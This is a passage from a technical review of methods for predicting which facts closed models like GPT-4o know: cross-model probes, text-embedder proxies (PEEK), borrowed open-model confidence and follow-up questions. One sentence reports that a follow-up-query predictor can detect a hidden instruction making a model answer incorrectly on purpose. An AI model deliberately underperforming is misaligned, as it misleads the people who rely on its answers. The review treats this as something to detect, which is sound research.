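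For trivia questions, Bakker and Louizos used 300 anchors and six open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, the table shows the AUC for probes trained on the model itself and the average AUC for probes trained on each of the other five.

| Test | Options | Model's own probe | Probes from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 2 | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 2 | 96.2% | 95.9% |
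| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 2 | 89.1% | 72.5% |
| SciQ | 4 | 98.6% | 97.9% |
| MMLU | 4 | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 4 | 84.1% | 73.5% |

Matching vector sizes cannot explain these results. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and depth, yet ordinary probes moved between them did no better than chance, while angle-based probes transferred well. Much of the loss on two-option TruthfulQA comes from Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model on that test. Every probe from another model was close to chance on Llama-3.2-3B, though its own probe worked well.

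These probes predict which option is correct, not whether the model knows the answer. If the correct option is B, the label is B even for a model that chooses A, whereas a knowledge label would mark that model as not knowing the answer. The 95.9% on MMLU therefore does not show how well a transferred probe would find the questions that a particular model gets wrong. Bakker and Louizos also predicted which option the model would choose, with AUCs of at least 98% after transfer when they picked the source probe by its results on the other models. But the probe reads the hidden state just before the model writes its choice, so the state should already contain that choice.

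The label in their mathematics test is closer to a measure of knowledge. The probe reads the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicts whether the model's final answer will be right. Probes trained on the model itself reached an AUC of 81.8%, and probes trained on other models reached 75.2%. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, probes trained on other models reached only 52.4%, although probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 78%. Transfer to GPT-OSS did work on the trivia tests. A probe that transfers to several model families may therefore fail on another, even on the same task.

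Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes that predict which questions a model cannot answer. They asked three open models 4,000 PopQA questions, six times each, and labeled a question "unknown" if none of the six answers was correct. To connect two models, they fitted a linear map on ordinary Wikipedia text:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

A probe moved through such a map kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probe. However, the models had declined to answer most of the "unknown" questions, so the probe may mostly detect that a model is about to decline to answer.

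The linear map also shows why evidence from moved probes matters for GPT-4o. If w is a probe on B's hidden states, then

w · h_B ≈ w · (M h_A + b) = (Mᵀw) · h_A + w · b

The right-hand side is a linear probe on A's hidden states. If a map like this held between Llama and GPT-4o, any linear probe on GPT-4o would have an approximate counterpart on Llama, and a researcher could try to find it from GPT-4o's answers alone. But the maps between open models explained only 48% to 70% of the variation in hidden states on ordinary text, and only 13% to 47% on the texts that Sadeghi and Becker used to study truthfulness and sentiment. A map may therefore miss whatever is peculiar to the target model.

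### The convergence hypothesis

The usual reason to expect an open model's hidden states to work as a proxy is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when they differ in design or when one processes images and the other text. The suggested causes include overlapping training data, similar training goals and growing size. Because the models all learn from the same world, they would approach the same statistical picture of it. GPT-4o and Llama, though built by different companies, would then both place similar facts close together.

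Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the evidence for the hypothesis came from flaws in the measurements. Many similarity measures give scores above zero even for unrelated vectors, and the excess grows with the number of dimensions in the vectors relative to the number of texts compared. Larger models have vectors with more dimensions, so they can seem more alike for this reason alone. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer models give 1,024 pairs and two 80-layer models give 6,400, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

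To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the texts so that each vector from one model was paired with the wrong vector from the other. They then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, to see what scores arise by chance. After this correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared. An item's nearest neighbors were still often the same in both models, but their distances from it were not. *Neighborhood overlap* is the share of an item's k nearest neighbors that two models have in common. For n items with unrelated vectors, it averages k/(n − 1), or 1% for ten neighbors among 1,001 items, so chance inflates it very little.

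*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) accepts this finding but warns against a simple contrast between local and global similarity, because the measures also differ in what they compare. Overlap depends only on which items are nearest, while many global scores depend on the distances themselves.

Agreement about neighbors offers limited help when the sample is small. It would support predicting GPT-4o's label for a fact from the labels of the most similar facts. But if researchers sample one fact in a thousand, the sample has only about a 1% chance of including any of a fact's ten nearest neighbors, so the probe has to rely on more distant facts, where the evidence for convergence is weaker.

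Even if the hypothesis is right, it gives researchers only a reason to try an open model as a proxy. It suggests that patterns in Llama's vectors may match patterns in GPT-4o's answers, and researchers can test for such a match on held-out facts. All the comparisons involve models whose hidden states researchers can read, so they do not show that GPT-4o resembles Llama internally. The two models may also have learned different facts. For example, both might represent Mass Mental as similar to other rock bands, while only one has learned that Stevie Salas is a member.

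Sadeghi and Becker's probes transferred well between models, but the models agreed only moderately on which questions they could not answer. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.56 and 0.65. Suppose two models can each answer 20% of the questions. They would agree on 68% of all questions by chance, and on about 87% with a kappa of 0.6. Each model would still be unable to answer roughly a third of the questions that the other could.

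## Text embedders as a proxy, and the GPT-4o results

Sharma and colleagues used Llama's hidden states mainly as a baseline. Their own method, PEEK (Proxy Embeddings to Estimate Knowledge), published in August 2025, uses text embedders instead. They report that it predicts a model's answers with up to 90% accuracy.

### How PEEK works

For the fact (Stevie Salas, associatedBand, Mass Mental), the template gives the sentence "Mass Mental is an associated band of Stevie Salas." An embedder E turns this sentence into a vector, and a linear layer with weights W, which is simply a linear probe, turns the vector into a score for the fact f:

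s(f) = Wᵀ E(f)

The embedder is frozen, so training changes only W. The aim is for s(f) to match the result of testing the target model on f.

The definition of a match depends on the test. For yes/no answers and for claims taken from free text, the label is 1 or 0, and training minimizes the binary cross-entropy, the same loss used for a probe on hidden states. If the target knows a fact (label 1), an estimate of 90% adds 0.105 to the loss and an estimate of 10% adds 2.303, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

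The logit and activation tests give a real number v instead of a label. Sharma and colleagues then use a distillation loss, which trains one model to imitate another's scores. In full, it reads

−Σ [q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)], with q = σ(v/T), p = σ(s/T) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The temperature T is set to 1, 5 or 10, and higher values keep large scores distinguishable. With T = 1, scores of 15 and 20 both give a q of almost exactly 1, while with T = 10 they give 0.82 and 0.88. The published formula omits the minus sign and the second term. Minimizing it as written would push every output down without limit, so the software presumably uses the full form.

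The two collections of facts, DBP100k and YAGO310, come from the databases DBpedia and YAGO. Sharma and colleagues also drew samples of 1% and 10%, with the same 80/10/10 split, but based their main results on the 0.1% samples because these need the fewest queries. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, changing the sample size moved the AUC by at most 5 points and the accuracy by at most 10.

They chose six sentence embedders that do well on MTEB, a standard benchmark for embedders. NVE2 (from Nvidia), Linq and GTE are large embedders built from language models with about 7 billion parameters. MPNET, GIST and MXBAI are much smaller and belong to an older family of text encoders.

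The seventh proxy, ULTRA, is a graph neural network. It works on a graph of the facts instead of text, with entities as points and relations as the links between them. ULTRA represents each entity by the paths that connect it to others, and it is trained to predict whether a link exists.

### Results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini

The table gives AUCs in percent for true facts that the target judged directly, without reasoning first.

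| Proxy | GPT-4o, DBP100k | GPT-4o-mini, DBP100k | GPT-4o, YAGO310 | GPT-4o-mini, YAGO310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq | 82.0 | 85.1 | 64.1 | 82.8 |
| NVE2 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 64.7 | 83.0 |
| GTE | 76.6 | 81.7 | 65.0 | 80.5 |
| MXBAI | 70.5 | 73.3 | 62.4 | 74.1 |
| GIST | 70.1 | 71.7 | 61.6 | 73.1 |
| MPNET | 68.1 | 73.3 | 60.8 | 77.5 |
| ULTRA | 60.1 | 66.3 | 62.8 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B hidden states | 58.6 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 79.7 |

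On DBP100k, the best embedder's AUC for GPT-4o is 23 points higher than that of Llama's hidden states. On YAGO310, every proxy scores between 60 and 67 for GPT-4o, and Llama's hidden states score highest.

Accuracy looks better on DBP100k than on YAGO310. For GPT-4o, the embedders score between 87.5% and 88.7% on DBP100k, where the published majority baseline is 69.5%. On YAGO310 they score between 54.5% and 60.3%, against a baseline of 51.2%.

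GPT-4o's answers were easier to predict when it reasoned first. Linq's AUC rose from 82.0% to 88.7% on DBP100k and from 64.1% to 78.1% on YAGO310. Reasoning may make the answers less sensitive to the random choice between "True" and "False" in the prompt, which the embedder has no access to. But NVE2 gained only about one point on YAGO310, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The probes did not simply memorize names, because most entities in the test sets never appeared in the training facts: 191 of 347 in DBP100k and 209 of 230 in YAGO310. DBP100k's facts may have been easier to predict because a larger share of its test entities had appeared in training.

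### Checking the main table

An accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of test facts. Both are whole numbers, so the published percentages limit how large the test set can have been. Sharma and colleagues don't discuss these denominators, which come from arithmetic on their figures. The table below shows that arithmetic for some of the DBP100k results.

| Row | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
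|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 69.49% = 123/177 | 66.67% = 118/177 |
| Llama hidden states | 73.45% = 130/177 | 66.10% = 117/177 |
| GIST | 88.65% = 656/740 | 90.42% = 670/741 |
| Linq | 88.11% = 652/740 | 91.09% = 675/741 |
| GTE | 87.57% = 648/740 | 90.42% = 670/741 |

In the published DBP100k table, the majority and hidden-state rows are consistent with a test set of 177 facts in all five columns, while most of the embedder rows for the GPT models are consistent with about 740. The published figures may be averages over several runs, which can make a small test set look larger, but it would take at least 20 runs on 177 facts to get an average of 90.42%. The embedders and the hidden states were therefore probably tested on different sets of facts.

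A second reason for caution is that GIST, GTE and MXBAI all have exactly 90.42% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini, although their AUCs are 71.7%, 81.7% and 73.3%. The most likely explanation, as with the shared 73.45% for Llama-3.1-8B, is that each probe gave every fact the same label. If so, about 90% of the test facts had that label, and Linq's 91.09% represents only five more correct predictions than giving every fact that label.

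A majority of 90% conflicts with the published baseline of 66.67%, and with the finding that GPT-4o-mini answered 64.6% of the true facts in the 0.1% sample correctly. The embedders' test set may have included false statements, which could explain the conflict. Sharma and colleagues ran separate experiments with one or ten false statements for each true one. A tenth of a 0.1% sample should contain about 70 true facts, and ten false versions of each would bring the total to 770. If GPT-4o-mini rejected 93% of the false statements, the share labeled "known" would be about 90%. This explanation fits only roughly, and the published table's caption mentions only true facts.

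If that is what happened, the AUCs are also misleading. Suppose GPT-4o-mini knows 45 of the 70 true facts and correctly rejects 651 of the 700 false statements. A probe that separated true sentences from false ones, but had no information about which true facts the model knows, would still reach an AUC of about 64%. Sharma and colleagues found that AUCs usually rise as they add false statements. A more likely reason than the class imbalance they suggest is that the false statements are easier to predict. AUC compares pairs of one known and one unknown fact, so an imbalance alone does not raise it.

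The list of entities doesn't resolve the conflict. Each fact contains two entities, so a test set with 347 entities needs at least 174 facts, which is consistent with 177. By the same reasoning, the training, validation and test sets together contain at least 1,001 facts, although 0.1% of DBP100k is only about 698. False statements or rounding up for rare relation types could explain the excess. Sharma and colleagues have released their code and data, so a rerun could settle the question. Until then, the DBP100k comparison between embedders and hidden states is unreliable.

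YAGO310 does not have this problem. Nearly all the GPT models' accuracies on it, including those in the majority and hidden-state rows, are consistent with the same 121 facts. GPT-4o knew about half of these facts, which agrees reasonably well with its published base rate.

With 121 facts, however, an AUC of 66.5% has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 76%. The 1.5-point lead over the best embedder, GTE, is far too small to show that hidden states are better, even though scoring both on the same facts makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

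Sharma and colleagues conclude that sentence embedders beat all the baselines, including the hidden states, in almost all cases. Each collection has 24 comparisons, covering six embedders and two target models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each with and without reasoning. By AUC, the embedders win all 24 on DBP100k but only 6 on YAGO310. The support for the claim therefore comes mostly from DBP100k, where the rows may not be comparable. In their own average ranking on YAGO310, the hidden states come second of eight, behind Linq.

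The hidden states also had a small advantage, because Sharma and colleagues report the best of three layers. Overall, an embedder can predict GPT-4o's answers better than chance, but it is unclear whether it predicts them better than an open model's hidden states do.

### Low-rank tuning and the graph network

A frozen embedder might be missing information that further training could bring out. Sharma and colleagues tested this with low-rank tuning (LoRA), which changes the embedder's own weights in a restricted way. It adds an update to a weight matrix Θ:

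Θ′ = Θ + (α/r) BA

B has only r columns, and A has only r rows. With r = 8, updating a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

They tried low-rank tuning with α = r = 8 on 1% of DBP100k, using NVE2, MPNET and ULTRA to predict GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's answers. It did no better than training W alone. They see this as evidence that the embedders already hold the relevant information in a form that a linear layer can use. Alternatively, the roughly 5,600 training facts may have been too few to improve an embedder that had already learned from far more text.

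ULTRA did worst among the embedding models overall, even though its training data included both DBP100k and YAGO310. Sharma and colleagues infer that language models do not organize facts by the shortest paths in a graph built from Wikipedia. A simpler explanation may be that ULTRA was trained to separate links that exist from links that don't, which is a poor match for this problem because every fact in the main test is supposed to be a real link. ULTRA also does not take the name "Stevie Salas" as input, so it cannot use information about him from other text.

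For GPT-4o on YAGO310, however, ULTRA's AUC of 62.8% is slightly higher than those of the three small sentence embedders. An entity's place in the graph may roughly indicate how well known it is, and well-known entities are usually easier for a language model.

### Predicting scores instead of answers

With log-probabilities, a predictor could predict something more precise than "yes" or "no". Sharma and colleagues predicted a similar quantity for Llama-3.1-8B, the logit of the expected word. On 1% of DBP100k, the average error ranged from 2.36 for Linq to 4.30 for MPNET. On YAGO310 it ranged from 1.64 for NVE2 to 1.84 for MXBAI.

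These errors seem large, and Sharma and colleagues describe them as quite high. A raw logit for one word doesn't translate directly into a probability, but if the numbers were log-odds (the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no"), an error of 2.36 would turn a probability of 50% into 91%. The results don't include the error from always predicting the average, so they don't show how much the embedders contributed.

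The errors were smaller in the activation test, which takes its labels from a probe on Llama's hidden states. They ranged from 0.47 to 0.57 with the last layer and the 0.1% samples, and from 0.07 to 0.11 with layer 15 and the 1% samples. The two settings differ in both layer and sample size, so the improvement can't be attributed to either alone. A smaller error may also only mean that the scores being predicted vary less. Sharma and colleagues ran neither of these tests on GPT-4o.

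### Claims from generated text

The FActScore results look stronger. Here the embedder reads a single claim from a passage that the target model wrote, and the probe predicts whether the knowledge base supports it. The AUCs for the two OpenAI models and the three open ones were:

| Target | NVE2 | Linq | GTE | Range for the three small embedders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 84.8 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 80.7–80.9 |
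| ChatGPT | 79.7 | 78.9 | 77.6 | 67.9–70.2 |
| Alpaca | 90.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 84.4–86.1 |
| Vicuna | 86.9 | 88.2 | 87.3 | 81.5–83.2 |
| StableLM | 86.1 | 85.9 | 86.8 | 71.2–79.9 |

Accuracy is again less impressive. For StableLM, all three small embedders score exactly 83.72%, which matches 216 correct out of 258 claims and again suggests that the answer is the same for every claim. The best embedder, GTE, gets 222 right, only six more.

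These predictions could also be a kind of fact-checking. If an embedder's vector reflects whether a claim is true, a probe can predict the label without learning anything about the model that wrote the claim. For example, a probe might recognize that a biography has wrongly given a chemist a career in professional football. That would still be useful for catching errors.

The random split may also help the probe, because claims from the same biography can land in both the training and test sets. The probe could then learn that a model's claims about a certain obscure person are usually wrong. Splitting the data by person would remove this shortcut.

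### Why an embedder might predict GPT-4o's answers

An embedder has no access to GPT-4o, so any success must come from something that its vectors have in common with GPT-4o's answers. Sharma and colleagues point to shared training text and similar architecture. The embedders' origins and training data differ considerably:

| Embedder | Starting point | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| NVE2 | Mistral 7B | Public datasets and 120,000 examples written by the open model Mixtral |
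| Linq | E5-Mistral, an embedder built on Mistral 7B | Benchmark data and text written by language models, including GPT models |
| GTE | A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | Not disclosed |
| GIST | BGE-large, an older type of encoder | Public collections of text pairs |
| MXBAI | An older type of encoder | Not disclosed |
| MPNET | An older type of encoder | About a billion sentence pairs |

Sharma and colleagues list NVE2's training data as unknown, but Nvidia's paper on the model, *NV-Embed* (2024), describes it in detail. The data includes Natural Questions, HotpotQA, SQuAD and FEVER, which are datasets of questions and claims whose answers or evidence come from Wikipedia. DBP100k and YAGO310 also come largely from Wikipedia, which is almost certainly in GPT-4o's training data too. All of these models are likely to have learned about subjects that appear often in such text.

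The training method may preserve the details that matter. In contrastive learning, an embedder sees a query together with a relevant passage and several irrelevant ones. With q as the vector of the query, d⁺ as that of the relevant passage, and τ as a small constant, a standard form of the loss is

−log [ e^(q·d⁺/τ) / Σ e^(q·d/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the passages. The loss falls as the query moves closer to its own passage and away from the others. In a batch of 100 pairs, each query can use the other 99 passages as irrelevant examples.

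Most of those are easy to reject, so developers add "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't answer the query. Nvidia's researchers used E5-Mistral as a teacher to find them for NVE2. They discarded any candidate that scored above 95% of the true passage's score, since it might answer the query. If the true passage scored 0.80, the limit was 0.76. To tell a passage about one guitarist from passages about similar guitarists, an embedder needs to represent more than the general topic.

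Whether an embedder was built from a language model also seems to matter. In seven of the eight sets of GPT results, the three large embedders, which were built from Mistral and Qwen, all have higher AUCs than the three small ones. The exception is GPT-4o with reasoning on YAGO310, where NVE2 has a lower AUC than GIST and MXBAI. The large embedders also do better for all five models in the FActScore test. This may be because of what Mistral and Qwen learned before they were converted into embedders, but the large embedders also have many more parameters, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

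NVE2 blurs the distinction between embedders and hidden states, because it computes its vector from the last-layer hidden states of a modified Mistral 7B. In effect, PEEK compares the hidden states of one open model after contrastive training with those of another without it. If the embedders really are better on DBP100k, the reason could be the contrastive training, the difference between Mistral and Llama, or the choice of layer. Hidden states from the original Mistral 7B would have been a more informative baseline, but Sharma and colleagues do not report them.

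### Text written by GPT models

The third possible reason is more troublesome. An embedder trained on text that a GPT model wrote may have picked up some of that model's knowledge directly. Sharma and colleagues think knowledge generated by GPT models probably leaked into the training of some embedders. They argue that this doesn't affect their main result, that embedders can predict a model's answers efficiently.

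That is a reasonable defense if the goal is only to predict GPT-4o well. It is a weaker defense of the broader claim that text embedders can estimate the knowledge of language models in general. A proxy that works because it learned from GPT models may do worse on Claude or Gemini, which Sharma and colleagues did not test.

Linq has the clearest link to GPT models. *TabEmbed* (2026), a comparison of embedders, describes it as a descendant of E5-Mistral, which was trained on a large amount of synthetic data from GPT-4, according to *NV-Embed*. Linq's developers then added more GPT data, and *Linq-Embed-Mistral Technical Report* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists generating and filtering it among the contributors' tasks.

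Nvidia trained NVE2 from Mistral 7B itself, without synthetic data from proprietary models. GPT-4 could have influenced NVE2 only indirectly, mainly through the hard negatives that E5-Mistral helped to choose. Yet on direct answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the AUCs of NVE2 and Linq differ by less than 1.5 points on both collections. PEEK therefore doesn't seem to need an embedder trained heavily on GPT-written text.

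Leakage should also help Linq more when the target is a GPT model than when it is Llama. The DBP100k results fit this prediction. Linq roughly ties with NVE2 on direct answers from the GPT models but trails it by 16 points when the target is Llama-3.1-8B. On YAGO310, however, Linq leads NVE2 by almost 9 points for Llama and has no lead for the two GPT models' direct answers. Because these results conflict, they can neither establish leakage nor rule it out. A better test would use two embedders that differ only in whether their training text came from a GPT model to predict the answers of both GPT-4o and a model from another company.

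### Later tests with open models

Other researchers have since compared embedders with hidden states on larger test sets. They used open models as targets, so the results apply to GPT-4o only by analogy.

Ashuach and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to predict which questions Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B would answer correctly. The target model's own hidden states predicted this only slightly better than the embedder on factual questions, and no better on mathematics. For two of the three targets, the best other model's hidden states did about as well as the target's own, so they were at most slightly better than the embedder. This small difference is more consistent with the YAGO310 results than with the large gap on DBP100k.

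Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also compared an OpenAI embedder with the target's own hidden states when the questions change. They took the predictors trained on trivia questions from TriviaQA and applied them to three narrower kinds of question: which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won an Olympic event. The table shows the average AUC over their six open models.

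| Test questions | Embedder with logistic regression | Target's own hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80.7% | 77.6% |
| Cities | 68.3% | 84.2% |
| Birth years | 65.7% | 74.9% |
| Olympic medals | 61.3% | 66.5% |

On the new kinds of question, the embedder lost in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and question type. A probe on an embedder may learn which topics in the training set are hard for the target, and that pattern may not hold elsewhere. PEEK avoids this problem in its main tests because it draws training and test facts from the same collection, with the same mix of relations. A company that trained a probe on GPT-4o's answers about bands and cities could not expect the same AUC on drug interactions and would have to collect new labels.

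Another option is to train a whole language model as the predictor, though this takes far more computing than fitting a linear layer to an embedder's vectors. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tunes Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions are right. When the predictor could read the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. This may be simply because a stronger model knows the correct answer and notices that Llama's is different. The paper therefore repeats the test with the question alone, and again finds little sign that a model has special knowledge of its own correctness. This question-only version could work for a closed model in the same way as PEEK, since it needs the target's answers only for training.

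## Confidence scores from an open model and from follow-up questions

A model's output probabilities can also indicate what it knows. A model is usually more likely to be wrong when it spreads its probability over several answers than when it puts nearly all of it on one. When a company hides the target's probabilities, researchers can use another model's instead, or ask the target further questions about its answer. Most of these methods come from work on whether to trust an answer the target has just given.

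### Borrowing Llama's confidence

In November 2023, neither GPT-4 nor Claude gave users any probabilities. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) first asked GPT-4 to state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. They used 12 sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, law and algebra, with up to 250 questions from each. GPT-4 gave exactly 0.9 for half the questions and used only eight different values, so many right and wrong answers had the same stated confidence.

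They then kept GPT-4's answer but took the confidence from Llama 2 70B, an open model. For a question x:

answer = y_GPT-4(x), confidence = C_Llama(x)

C_Llama(x) is the probability that Llama gives to its own answer, which may differ from GPT-4's. If GPT-4 answers B while Llama answers C with a probability of 80%, GPT-4's answer gets a confidence of 0.8, even though Llama gives B a probability of at most 20%. The score can therefore work only if GPT-4 tends to be wrong on the questions where Llama's confidence is low.

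The two kinds of confidence can also be mixed:

C(x) = (1 − α) C_GPT-4(x) + α C_Llama(x)

The best α for GPT-4 was 0.4. If GPT-4's stated confidence is 0.9 for two answers and Llama's confidence is 0.5 for one and 0.8 for the other, the mixed scores are 0.74 and 0.86, which breaks the tie. An α of only 0.001 gave most of the benefit, which suggests that Llama helped mainly by breaking ties.

The headline results use a different "AUC" from the one defined earlier. Shrivastava and colleagues average GPT-4's accuracy over all levels of coverage. Accuracy at 20% coverage, for example, is GPT-4's accuracy when it answers only the 20% of questions with the highest confidence scores. Random confidence scores therefore give an AUC equal to GPT-4's ordinary accuracy, 73.5%, instead of 50%. For a model with accuracy a, a perfect ranking gives a(1 − ln a), which averages about 94.8% over the 12 sets.

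| Confidence score for GPT-4's answers | Average accuracy over coverage | AUC as defined earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Llama's confidence | 82.1% | 65.7% |
| Mixture of the two | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Stated confidence, repeated sampling | 82.8% | 71.9% |
| Mixture with repeated sampling | 84.6% | 74.1% |
| Perfect ranking | about 94.8% | 100% |

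The best combination scores about halfway between random and perfect, and it needs five samples from GPT-4 per question. Llama's confidence alone beat GPT-4's stated confidence on 9 of the 12 sets by the coverage measure and on 8 by the ordinary AUC. Its average lead in ordinary AUC was only 0.7 points, and on TruthfulQA it was about 12 points worse. Llama's confidence helped far more with GPT-3.5, whose stated confidence was almost useless, raising the AUC from 51.4% to 70.8%.

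Stated confidence can still be unreliable in newer models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow test of whether models can judge a writer's age, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o reported higher confidence when they were wrong than when they were right. For Claude Fable 5, the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12.

### Scoring the answer that the target gave

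An open model can compute the probability of each token in the target's answer instead of answering the question itself. This technique is called teacher forcing. In the example above, Llama would give option B a low probability, so GPT-4's answer would get a low score.

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 to imitate GPT-4, using ten GPT-4 answers to each of 100 prompts. They also trained a second network to distinguish the imitations from GPT-4's real answers, and trained Llama to make them harder to distinguish. They then ran new GPT-4 answers through Llama and converted its logits into a reliability score, based mainly on the tokens where its predictions were least certain.

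On TruthfulQA, this score predicted whether GPT-4's answers were right with an AUC of 80.8%. The same Llama model without the imitation training on GPT-4's answers reached 77.8%, which is about nine tenths as far above the 50% expected by chance. The three-point gain from training is about as large as the reported uncertainty of 2.8 points. On biomedical and trivia questions, the trained model reached only 69% to 70%.

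This kind of score may partly be a fact-check that depends on Llama's knowledge rather than GPT-4's. The embedders' predictions about generated claims may likewise be partly a fact-check.

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer penalizes long answers, since 100 tokens with a probability of 95% each give a product of 0.6%. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports that such products were nearly useless for long actions by AI agents. Averaging the log-probabilities corrects for length. The surrounding prompt also has a large effect. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), token probabilities for the same answers gave AUCs from 57.3% to 77.5%, depending on the prompt the researchers used when measuring them.

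In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) applied the idea to agents that write code or call software tools. On difficult coding problems, a large open model's probability that the code was correct had an AUC of 82.5%, against 59.8% for the closed agent's own stated confidence. However, Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to actions that a reader can judge from the request and the action alone. This excludes cases that depend on an outside fact, such as whether Stevie Salas played in Mass Mental.

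### Asking the target about its answer

In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) get their information from the target instead of a proxy. After the target answers a question, they ask it roughly 50 fixed yes/no questions. They wrote some themselves, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", and generated 40 more with GPT-4. Many have nothing to do with the answer, such as "Do you have a personality?"

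For a question x, an answer a and a follow-up question q_j, they record

z_j = P("yes" | x, a, q_j)

where the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to one. The software asks each follow-up separately. The result is a vector z of about 50 numbers, to which they add the target's confidence before and after answering and, for questions with fixed options, its probabilities for the options. They then train a linear predictor on 1,000 to 5,000 answers that they have marked right or wrong. It works like a linear probe, except that its inputs are the target's replies.

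The follow-up method often did better than a probe on the target's own hidden states. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3 70B, an open model that allows both methods, and GPT-4o-mini, a closed model that allows only the follow-up method.

| Test | Llama: hidden states | Llama: follow-ups | GPT-4o-mini: follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71.2% | 95.3% | 67.8% |
| SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia text) | 70.7% | 89.4% | 71.1% |
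| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.5% | 90.1% | 77.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 94.8% | 96.4% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (hallucinations) | 59.7% | 60.0% | 65.3% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 55.1% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| DHate (hate speech) | 100.0% | 79.0% | 74.8% |

The hidden-state probe probably overfit, because Llama 3 70B's hidden states have 8,192 numbers and the researchers trained the probe on only 1,000 answers. The large gaps on the first two tests therefore don't show that 50 replies contain more information than a hidden state. When the researchers trained the probe on SQuAD and tested it on Natural Questions, its AUC fell to 49%, while the follow-up predictor still reached 89.6%. When trained on Natural Questions and tested on SQuAD, the follow-up predictor reached 79.3%. Both datasets consist of factual questions, so these results are weak evidence of how well either method would transfer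 to a very different subject.

GPT-4o-mini's results are much weaker. On Natural Questions, the follow-up method had an AUC of 67.8%, slightly below the 69.6% from checking how often ten sampled answers agree. GPT-4o-mini may have scored lower than Llama because OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens in these experiments, so some of the "yes" and "no" probabilities may have been missing. The Llama scores might also be unusually high because some of that model's wrong answers had an odd form that was easy to detect. In either case, it isn't reasonable to expect 95% for a closed model.

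Sam and colleagues also replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences, including one about winds in an ancient forest. The probability of "yes" after such a sentence still helped to predict whether the answer was right, though usually less than the real follow-ups did. The linear predictor uses any pattern in the replies that goes with errors, even if the pattern makes no sense to a reader, so the replies shouldn't be treated as honest reports by the target about its own knowledge.

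These replies depend on which target is answering, unlike an embedder's vector. A predictor trained on them could tell GPT-4o-mini from three other models with an AUC of 99.8%. It could also usually detect a hidden instruction to answer incorrectly, with an accuracy of 92.6% for GPT-4o-mini on BoolQ. An auditor could use such a predictor to notice that a company has replaced one model with another. But two models may answer a question about personality differently even if they know the same facts.

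Where the interface returns only text, the software can estimate z_j from the share of "yes" among k replies. With n training answers, the error in the predictor's weights then shrinks roughly in proportion to

1/√n + √n/k

The second term vanishes only if k grows faster than √n, so a larger training set also requires more samples for each follow-up.

In an experiment with GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, estimating probabilities from samples instead of using the exact values lowered the AUC by less than 2 points. This is weaker evidence for sampling than it seems, because the AUC with exact probabilities was only 58.9%, and 2 points would be over a fifth of that 8.9-point advantage over chance. Sam and colleagues also simulated the samples by drawing "yes" or "no" from GPT-3.5's reported probabilities, whereas real samples would include replies that are neither. Some models also give the same reply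 almost every time. Zhao and colleagues found that one family of closed models produced identical tool calls in 94% to 96% of repeated attempts. With so little variation, repeated sampling shows that the model is consistent but not whether it is correct.

### LSCL: a network trained on answers and their probabilities

The target's own token probability is another possible input, where an interface provides it. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM*, use it in a method called LSCL (LLM-Supervised Confidence Learning). A small neural network reads the question and the target's answer through BERT, an older text encoder, together with the probability p that the target gave to its answer. The network then predicts a score c, defined for the training questions as

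c = p if the answer is right, c = 1 − p if it is wrong

A right answer with a probability of 95% scores 0.95, and a wrong answer with the same probability scores 0.05. Calculating c requires the correct answer, so for new questions the network has to predict c.

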